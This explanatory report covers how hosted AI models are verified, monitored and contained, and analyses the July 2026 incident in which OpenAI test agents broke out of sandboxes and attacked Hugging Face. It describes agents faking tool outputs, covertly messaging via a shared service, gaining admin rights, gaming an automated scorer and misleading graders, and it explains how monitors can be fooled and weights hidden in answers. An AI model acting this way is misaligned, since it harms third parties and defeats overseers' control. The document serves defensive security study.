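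In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how much a protected environment that supports attestation slows a model down. They ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. The protected version produced about 3% fewer tokens per second with 64 requests at once, and 15% fewer with a single request. The first token arrived 6 to 11 milliseconds later. The slowdown might be different for a large model spread over many chips.

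Cai and colleagues consider hardware attestation the most robust defence against a host that secretly swaps models. The main obstacle is adoption, because the host must buy suitable hardware and agree to provide the attestation statements. Outsiders also need access to enough of the software to work out what the measurements should be. Customers who use attestation have to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the host operator's word.

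Attestation shows which software a machine loaded, but not whether the model behaves well. A model that acquired unwanted goals in training still has a valid hash. A forged letter that misleads the payment agent arrives after the measurement and changes none of the measured files. An intruder who exploits a flaw in approved software while it runs may also leave the measurements unchanged.

### Testing a model through its interface

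Many services offer no attestation, so researchers have looked for ways to identify a model from its answers. A host can save money by serving a smaller model or by quantising the right one (storing its weights with fewer digits). It may also have trained the model further. Any of these changes could weaken the refusals that the developer tested.

Asking a hosted model for its name is not a reliable way to identify it. Cai and colleagues instructed models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba to present themselves as Meta's Llama, and the models usually did. When asked about their size or quantisation, models gave reliable answers less than 5% of the time.

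Comparing individual answers does not work either, because models normally pick each word partly at random. Cai and colleagues compared commercial services' answers to 100 prompts with those from their own copies of two models. Even with the randomness switched off, the answers never matched exactly, probably because the chips and software differed.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed an early method that compares whole collections of answers. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token or character. It then calculates

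average match within the trusted answers + average match within the service's answers − 2 × average match between the two groups.

If the trusted answers and the service's answers come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. Suppose two trusted answers match at 30 of 50 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service, but a trusted answer matches one from the service at only 22. The result is 30 + 30 − (2 × 22), or 16. To judge whether 16 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the result each time. If very few shuffles give a result that high, the models probably differ.

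In simulations with about 250 answers, the test detected a typical change, such as quantisation or a hidden watermark, 77% of the time. It also detected further training more than half the time, even when the training covered only code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An operator that retrained a model to remove its refusals might therefore leave traces in unrelated answers.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, each serving one of four Meta Llama models through one of nine companies. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Chance alone should have produced less than one such result. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its version of one small Llama model differed from the original in its answers about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

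A provider may fail a test because it made a mistake or changed a setting, so failure does not prove dishonesty. Passing also does not prove that a model is unchanged. Together AI's endpoints passed every test, although the company had disclosed some use of quantisation. Liang co-founded Together AI, which according to the paper did not see the work before publication.

### Hosts that try to avoid detection

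A host that expects an audit can prepare for it. Cai and colleagues found that the same statistical test did no better than chance when a service sent only 20% of requests to a quantised model. A host can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

Some services report the probability the model assigned to each token. These probabilities are more revealing because they are sensitive to even small changes in the weights. However, the tester needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison, and the host can stop reporting the probabilities. In March 2025, neither Anthropic nor Amazon Bedrock provided them.

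*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that uses only the text a service returns. It ranks each answer from the service among answers from the trusted model. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest. The experiments covered quantised, retrained, jailbroken and completely replaced models.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that claim to pass requests on to well-known models. It uses Gao and colleagues' test to check three resellers. At one, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed from OpenAI's own on both mathematics and science questions. According to the study, passing the test does not certify a reseller, because the test covers only the questions in the sample.

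*KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, since different models know different obscure facts. It detected all 155 substitutions that it counted as economically relevant, across 16 endpoints. It wrongly rejected none of 16 genuine models, but that is a small sample. A method that wrongly rejected 17% of genuine models would still accept all 16 about one time in 20.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (October 2026) examines the short summaries of a model's reasoning that some services provide. It notes that tests based only on answers or style are often not robust to realistic model substitutions by the host.

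In principle, a host could replace this guesswork with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it ran a particular model correctly without revealing the weights. But Gao and colleagues cite an experiment in which producing the proof for a single prediction by a small image-recognition model took 41 minutes. For now, attestation is more practical for large language models, and output tests are useful when the host does not offer it.

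### Anthropic's three faults

A service can run the right model and still give bad answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that intermittently made Claude's answers worse between August and September 2025. The faults affected Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI differently.

| Fault | Platforms | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | All three | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour; at most 0.18% on Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Vertex AI |
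| A wrong setting damaged the choice of words | Anthropic's own service | Some requests to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 |
| A compiler error sometimes discarded the most likely word | Anthropic's own service | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

The first fault began on 5 August and became much worse after 29 August, when a routine change to how servers shared work sent more requests to the wrong machines. The second sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from the compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for the chips.

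Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. These checks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer could still earn a good score. Evaluation scores also varied even when nothing was wrong. Because three faults overlapped, users on different platforms reported different symptoms at different rates. Anthropic did not connect the surge in complaints on 29 August to that day's routine change.

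The compiler error was especially hard to trace because it depended on which operations ran before and after the affected one, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one run and fail on the next.

Privacy controls slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not freely examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the faults. According to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had identified the causes and put remedies in place by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began.

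Attestation probably would not have revealed any of this, because Anthropic had deployed the faulty settings and software itself, so the measurements would have matched the approved values. Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and promising to run them continuously on the systems that serve real users. It also promised tools for investigating complaints without sacrificing privacy.

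The insurer can reduce the conflict with privacy by writing test prompts about invented customers. The cloud company and the developer can then read every failed test without seeing anyone's correspondence. The insurer should also compare simple telemetry from month to month, such as answer length, refusal rate and the number of malformed tool calls. Engineers could treat a sudden change as a signal to start looking for the cause, although the change would not identify it.

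### How many tests are enough?

If a fault affects a share p of requests, a random test misses it with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, this must be no more than 5%, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

When p is 0.8%, the initial rate of Anthropic's first fault, the formula gives 373 tests. The table applies the formula to the other rates Anthropic reported.

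| Share of requests affected | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|
| 16% | 18 |
| 0.8% | 373 |
| 0.18% | 1,663 |
| 0.0004% | About 749,000 |

Even when Bedrock's failure rate peaked, a customer there would therefore have needed over four times as many tests as one whose requests failed at the original rate. Tests on Anthropic's own service would have revealed little about Bedrock, so the insurer should test the platform it uses.

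The formula assumes that every affected test reveals the fault. If Claude recovers from nine mistakes out of ten, only 0.08% of tests reveal the fault, and the number of tests needed rises to 3,744.

It also assumes that a healthy model always passes. Suppose a healthy model fails 5% of the tests for ordinary reasons. Out of 373 tests, a model without the fault will fail about 19 and a model with it will fail about 22. The number of failures normally varies by about four from one run to the next, so a difference of three does not show that the model has the fault. To detect the fault reliably, the insurer would need roughly 9,500 tests. It can avoid most of these by choosing tasks that a healthy model almost never gets wrong, such as copying a claim number exactly.

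The tests must also be independent. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had reached the wrong server, later requests in the same exchange would probably go there too. If the insurer sends all 373 tests in one conversation, they may all reach the same server and provide little more evidence than one test. The insurer should start a new session for each test and spread the tests over the day.

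### Logs that the agent cannot change

Test prompts show how a model behaves now, but the engineers need logs to find out why the payment agent entered a wrong amount last Tuesday. The harness may keep a full record, but a fault or an intruder in the harness could damage it. The gateway, the tool broker and the payment database should therefore keep their own records, preferably sending copies to a separate account as they write them.

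If these records all use the same request number and synchronised clocks, an investigator can follow a payment from the clerk's request to the bank. Each entry can also contain the hash of the previous one, so that the investigator can detect deleted or edited entries, as long as somebody has kept a recent hash elsewhere.

### Hugging Face's reconstruction

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had to reconstruct the actions of software it had never run. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company noticed the intrusion because a language model was sorting its security alerts and several weak signals together suggested an attack.

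Hugging Face's investigators had their own platform's logs and some of the agents' logs. While stopping the attack, they had recovered the agents' logs from another company's sandbox, which the agents had taken over and used as a base. The investigators matched commands in these logs with traces on their own servers. They recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters, according to the technical report quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

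The actions took place over about four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds. Most of them failed (Fortune, 2026), so the few that succeeded were hard to find. At one minute per action, a person would have needed about 290 hours to read the list. According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face called reconstruction by hand "impractical" and used AI for much of the work.

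Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on their own machines, which also kept stolen passwords from leaving the company. GLM-5.2 helped decode most of the commands that the agents had encrypted. Hugging Face advises others to prepare such a model before they need it.

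The reconstruction had gaps because the investigators recovered only some of the agents' logs and could not decode everything. The logs also did not identify the attacker, and neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI could identify the whole incident from its own evidence. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it still did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI named its own models on 21 July (Willison, 2026). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI discovered the connection when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

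### METR's review

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the other half. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their evidence, which included the contents of the agents' unauthorised message board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' work. The transcripts contained the agents' written reasoning, which Hugging Face had not received from OpenAI when it made its reconstruction.

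Hugging Face had inferred that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to its test, but METR concluded from the agents' reasoning that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Both explanations fit the commands, so logs of actions alone may not be enough to determine why an agent acted.

Having two sets of records also let METR check for missing data. It picked 100 messages at random from the board, looked in the transcripts for the actions that posted them, and estimated that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some transcripts had gaps because the agents' containers had reset, and some seemed to end early. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR reconstructed approximate times and checked its method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

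At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that the agents had faked. The agents had broken out of their containers and replaced part of the system that carried out their commands. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST", the output of a different, hidden command. The fakes that METR found were small and obvious experiments, and the steps that set them up were visible in the transcripts, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. If a tool broker that the agents could not reach had kept its own log, METR could have compared the transcripts with it.

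The message board had a similar weakness. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights on the system that stored it, and OpenAI didn't copy it until 20 July. METR found no sign that the agents had successfully changed or deleted messages, and thought it unlikely that they had.

METR also had to rely on AI because there was so much material. It used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time, and they often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, so METR also had to consider that the model might be covering for them in its analysis. METR found no specific case of this but was not confident that it would have noticed one. A second model from another company might have helped, though different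 models make some of the same mistakes.

METR could not query OpenAI's systems directly. OpenAI had also deactivated the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, so METR could not rerun it to test its own explanations. OpenAI set the dates the review covered, and the two organisations agreed on its seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, but METR said no removal had affected its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

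METR did not know why many of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July. Its review did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, what the agents did inside OpenAI's systems after 13 July, or how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation that included such causes could take weeks or months.

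## Do outside layers still work if the model is compromised?

How well an outside layer works depends on what has been compromised. As far as METR could tell, the agents in the July incident never edited the stored transcripts of their own work. But some of those transcripts contained false command outputs, because the agents had taken over the system that produced the outputs. Storing a record out of an agent's reach protects it from later edits but doesn't ensure that it was accurate to begin with.

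| Compromise | Filters that still work | Monitors that still work | Stopping methods that still work | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile input has redirected the model | Fixed rules in the tool broker, network limits; classifiers in part | Probes in part, gateway and broker logs; monitors that read the same text in part | All except asking the agent | The attacker controls only text |
| Somebody has altered the weights or training data | Broker rules, network limits, classifiers built on another model | Logs of actions; probes and test prompts in part | All except asking the agent | The software around the model is intact |
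| The model pursues goals of its own | Broker rules and network limits without gaps | Logs it cannot write to; monitors of its reasoning in part | Those beyond the reach of its accounts and tools | The model may look for gaps and choose its moment |
| Somebody has taken over the host | Gateway and broker filters | Gateway and broker logs, checks of answers on another machine | Closing the route at the gateway, permits checked there, removing power | Nothing on the host is trustworthy, but other machines are intact |
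| Somebody has copied the weights elsewhere | None around the copy; the broker still guards the insurer's own systems | Monitors at the systems the copy tries to reach | None held by the original operator, unless the new chips have a built-in lock | The copy runs on other people's machines |

### What each compromise leaves standing

Hostile input does the least lasting damage. If a forged letter persuades the insurer's payment agent to pay a criminal, the weights and host remain intact, and a new run without the letter is unaffected. Rules that ignore the letter's wording still work, such as a broker rule that holds every payment to a bank account added in the past week. Classifiers that read the letter are less dependable. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), US government testers developed an attack that hijacked ChatGPT Agent about half the time, despite several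 AI-based protections.

Restarting a model doesn't fix altered weights, because it reloads the same file. Remote attestation can reveal changes made to the file after its hash was computed, but not poisoned training data, which shaped the weights before then. An attacker may also tie the fault to a rare trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and test prompts without that phrase will miss it. Activation probes may also become unreliable, because they were trained on the original model's activations. Checks on actions are unaffected. The broker refuses a payment over the limit whether the model requested it by mistake or because of a planted fault.

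A model with its own goals may adapt to the controls around it, for example by trying another route after a refusal. In May 2026, METR documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some of the agents tried to hide what they had done. Models have also interfered with stop controls inside their own test environments, so a stop control belongs outside any environment where the agent can run commands.

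Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works. OpenAI has reported that such monitors are less reliable for GPT-6 Astra. Monitors that read the model's actions do not depend on that reasoning, but they may have trouble telling a harmful plan from a clumsy one.

An intruder with administrator rights on the host can switch off the probe, fake its scores and change any answer before it leaves. The gateway and the broker keep working if they run on other machines under other accounts, and so may a monitor on separate hardware, such as Nvidia's Sentry. Scaling the service to zero may not stop the model, because it relies on a Kubernetes program on each server to end the model's process, and the intruder may have disabled that program. Closing the route at the gateway or cutting the power doesn't depend on that program.

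### Four conditions for survival

A safety layer takes in evidence, reaches a verdict and enforces it on some route. A compromised model can falsify the evidence, tamper with the component that reaches the verdict, ignore the enforcement, or take a different route. A layer that survives must therefore meet four conditions:

- It does not need the model's cooperation. Cutting a network link meets this condition, but sending the agent a stop message does not.
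- The model's credentials cannot reach it. If the payment agent's login also opens the gateway's settings, the gateway is no safer than the agent. The same goes for any password that the agent could find.
- Its evidence does not come only from the model. An agent's report that it paid the right customer is weak evidence, while the bank's own record is much stronger.
- The model has no other path around it. A broker that checks every payment is useless if the sandbox can also contact the bank directly.

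Anderson's reference monitor had to be tamper-proof and always invoked, requirements that cover misused credentials and paths around the monitor. False evidence was less of a problem because his monitor judged requests, and a program that misstates which file it wants just gets the wrong file. A monitor of behaviour has to judge an account of what happened, which can be false.

If an intruder controls the host, the conditions apply to everything on it. An activation probe then fails them because the intruder has the host's passwords and can supply any score. The gateway meets them as long as the host's passwords don't give access to it and all answers leave through it.

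The July incident offers some support for keeping logs out of the agents' reach. The agents changed some action logs they could access, but the transcripts METR read did not come from those logs. OpenAI likewise found that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors used.

### How text can mislead a separate monitor

If the insurer runs a language-model monitor on another company's servers, the agent cannot change the monitor's files. But the monitor still has to read what the agent writes.

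Suppose the forged letter says that the claims manager has approved the payment and that reviewers should treat it as routine. The agent copies this into its notes, which are passed to the monitor. A language model has no firm boundary between text it should examine and text it should follow, so the letter may influence the monitor as it did the agent. The risk is greater if the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

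Text can also mislead a monitor without giving it any instructions. METR used AI models to read the July transcripts, and its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, described their analysis as "very credulous" in The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The rogue agents' code words, such as "poisoned", caused further confusion. The agents had not written their notes for METR's models, so a monitor that an agent is actively trying to deceive could do worse. OpenAI found that its agents sometimes produced output meant to mislead the automated grader, though it saw little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers.

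The insurer can add a second monitor that receives no free text. The broker would send it the amount, the recipient's account number, the date the insurer added that account, and whether the claims database contains an approval. The forged letter never reaches this monitor, so its wording has no effect. However, the monitor also doesn't receive the explanation for an unusual but legitimate payment, so it will raise more false alarms. When the two monitors disagree, an employee can call the claims manager.

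### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes which safety layers were in place, what they covered and how staff responded.

Each agent worked in a sandbox, and OpenAI controlled the agent's network access separately from the sandbox. Several layers that protect OpenAI's public products were missing. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests to measure the models' full ability. The agents also ran without the production system prompts, which are standing instructions to stay within bounds, and without auto-review. In auto-review, a second model examines tool calls that need extra permissions before they take effect. OpenAI monitored some models' written reasoning at the time, but it had concentrated on its staff's coding agents rather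 than research runs like these.

The sandboxes were supposed to be separate, but they shared a service called Artifactory, from which agents could install software packages. Artifactory had its own internet connection for downloading packages, and the agents used it to exchange messages and to reach the internet. The network controls on the sandboxes therefore failed the condition that there be no other path. Many research runs also used the same Artifactory credential, so staff could not withdraw one agent's access without affecting many others.

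OpenAI had several chances to stop the activity:

| Date | What staff or monitors noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | The observation did not lead to a wider response |
| 27 June | A scan of the research network | Staff investigated, and the run continued |
| 5 July | Unusual activity after Artifactory had stopped working | OpenAI took Artifactory offline, revoked agents' credentials and rebuilt the service |
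| 19 July | Unusual calls to identity systems | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Evidence of a link to the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI blocked the test and cut the sandboxes' outside connections |

The alert of 27 June was correct, and responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. But the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents broke into Hugging Face. Moving the monitor would not have changed the staff's advice, because the monitor had worked.

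OpenAI is developing a system that ends a test if nobody responds to an urgent alert. That would not have helped on 27 June either, because staff did respond. OpenAI also has a newer rule that teams should pause serious cases unless they can quickly rule out a real problem. That rule might have helped if the alert had counted as serious enough.

On 5 July, responders found that the agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs, restricted the requests agents could make to the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had internet access again. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July alert did not know about the message board or how significant the agents' communication was. An internal team had seen signs of the board and the internet access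 in late May, and the June responders had seen the board too.

OpenAI's report lists no internal alert during the main attack on Hugging Face, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer, to find out whether its own data had been affected.

The alert of 19 July arrived at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, just over five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, agents gained access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the cybersecurity monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials, but they may have been able to reach the monitor.

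The containment measures on 20 July were much broader than the repair two weeks earlier. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, initially denied the sandboxes all outbound network access, and removed Artifactory from the environment. It also required the research sandboxes to use small virtual machines, which separate agents from the server more strongly than containers do.

Finding every copy of the models took longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work with the main model's family had stopped. OpenAI later found another, little-used version and shut it down on 29 July. To stop a whole family of models, an operator needs a complete list of where they are running, and even OpenAI, which trained these models, did not have one at first.

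OpenAI concluded that safety controls must be independent, and that companies should expect agents to attack the controls. It is adding separate network restrictions at the sandbox and at the wider cluster of machines, so that a failure in one does not disable the other. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers believe better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

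### Would production safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI says that the safeguards in its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. It bases this on tests of three safeguards after the incident.

The production classifiers would plausibly have flagged the models' dangerous ExploitGym answers. But because ExploitGym's tasks involve hacking, a classifier that flags hacking tasks may block the whole test without distinguishing an agent that stays in its sandbox from one that escapes.

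In preliminary experiments, the production harness and system prompt reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test to less than 1% of its earlier level. This reduction depends on the model following its instructions, so it offers little reassurance if hostile text redirects the model or the model stops cooperating.

OpenAI also ran auto-review on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is the most relevant result for outside layers, because auto-review can block an action without the agent's agreement. But the agents in those records did not know about the reviewer and could not adapt to it, so auto-review might flag a smaller share of dangerous actions in a live test.

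METR and Redwood Research did not test the claim, because their review excluded OpenAI's safeguards, and they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. According to The Indian Express, Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, said the investigation covered only a small part of the events. He thought the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems was probably more important for judging the incident's severity and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem.

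The two organisations did examine OpenAI's internal monitoring in a separate pilot review from 21 July to 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. The review covered internal monitoring, so it does not show whether production safeguards would have stopped the July agents.

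CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports an estimate that the system could cover only about 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous actions it reads would then catch about 68% of all dangerous actions at the lower coverage and 85% at the higher, assuming dangerous actions are equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic. In July, however, they were concentrated in research runs, where OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning was weakest.

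### Checking answers for stolen weights

An intruder who controls a model's host may want to steal the weights. The operator can block file transfers and connections to unknown addresses, but the service still has to send answers to its users. The intruder could use steganography to hide pieces of the weights in those answers, choosing between words that fit almost equally well. Each answer would look normal, and an accomplice posing as a customer could collect the pieces.

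*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes a check that runs on a separate, trusted server. The check relies on the seed, a number that determines all of the model's random choices. The same weights, prompt and seed should produce almost the same answer every time.

1. The server that passes answers to customers logs each prompt, answer and seed.
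2. The verification server picks some of the answers at random. For each position in an answer, it works out which token the model should have chosen. It can process a whole answer at once, which takes less computing time than writing it.
3. It flags tokens that an honest host would be unlikely to produce, and the security team investigates large discrepancies.

The two servers do not always agree, because AI chips can round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. In the experiments, rounding left the choice open for about 2% of tokens. An intruder who wants to avoid the check has to hide data in those choices. If the check accepts k different tokens at some position, the choice among them can carry at most

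log₂ k bits.

The intruder can hide one bit at each position where two tokens are acceptable, and nothing where only one is. If a 1,000-token answer has two acceptable tokens at 20 positions and one everywhere else, the intruder can hide at most 20 bits in it. With a free choice from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens at every position, the intruder could hide 17 bits per token, or 17,000 bits in the whole answer.

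Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on open models with 3 billion to 30 billion weights. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the intruder's capacity to leak data to less than 0.5% of the original, so a theft would take over 200 times as long. They estimate that leaking a one-terabyte model through a busy service would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper reports the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the introduction.

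These results depend on several assumptions:

- The verification server is honest, and the intruder cannot alter the log.
- The intruder cannot predict or influence which answers the server will check.
- Every answer belongs to a logged prompt and leaves through the monitored server.
- The intruder does not use side channels, such as the timing of answers, or physically steal the equipment.

The method also does not cover a model that reveals its own weights as part of its normal behaviour. The trusted copy would produce the same answer, so the check would find no difference. The method therefore protects against a compromised host better than against a compromised model.

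Flagged tokens are hard to turn into a useful alarm. Rinberg and colleagues had left open how to combine evidence over time. A follow-up study, *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), tested an alarm that went off at the first token the 2025 classification labelled dangerous. Over 250 answers, this alarm went off for at least 98% of harmless streams of traffic and missed every stream from an intruder who did not know the seeds. Even one false flag per 10,000 tokens would produce about five across 250 harmless answers of 200 tokens each.

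Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues replaced this alarm with a running score that starts at 1. Suppose one harmless answer in ten contains a suspicious mismatch. The score could multiply by 5.5 after an answer with a mismatch and halve after an answer without one. For harmless traffic, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.

The score therefore doesn't grow on average unless mismatches become more common. If the alarm goes off at 200, the chance that harmless traffic will trigger it is at most 1 in 200, however long monitoring continues. The actual method averages seven such scores and allows another 1 in 200 for errors in estimating the normal mismatch rate. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, as long as the prompts, model and software stay similar to those used to set up the alarm.

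The new method caught every stream from an intruder who didn't have the seeds, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms in the tests. An intruder who knew the seeds and hid data only in near-ties was harder to catch. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method detected none of these leaks within 250 answers, even at the highest rate tested, 0.0304 bits per token.

At that rate, stealing a terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,400, which fits into a few dozen answers. The check can therefore make stealing a large model impractically slow, but it doesn't protect the passwords and keys on the same host.

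### After the weights have left

Once someone has a complete, readable copy of the weights, none of the original host's layers apply to that copy. Gateways, probes, permit checks and kill switches are programs and connections around the model, so another inference program can load the weights without contacting any of them. If the original operator stops renewing the permit, its own service stops but the copy keeps running. The new operator can also train out the model's refusals, as it could with any model whose weights are published.

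Encryption helps if the thief took only the encrypted file, but not if the weights leaked from a host that had decrypted them to run the model. Keeping fewer copies leaves a thief fewer places to steal from. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the affected family of models to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys.

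Anyone trying to stop a stolen copy has to work through the people and machines it now depends on. A cloud company can close the thief's account if it finds out what the account is running. A chip with a built-in licence could shut off, if such chips were in use.

The insurer's tool broker can still refuse the stolen copy's requests, because it treats the copy like any other unknown client. That protection fails if the thief also took the agent's credentials, so the insurer should revoke every password and key that the compromised machines could have exposed.
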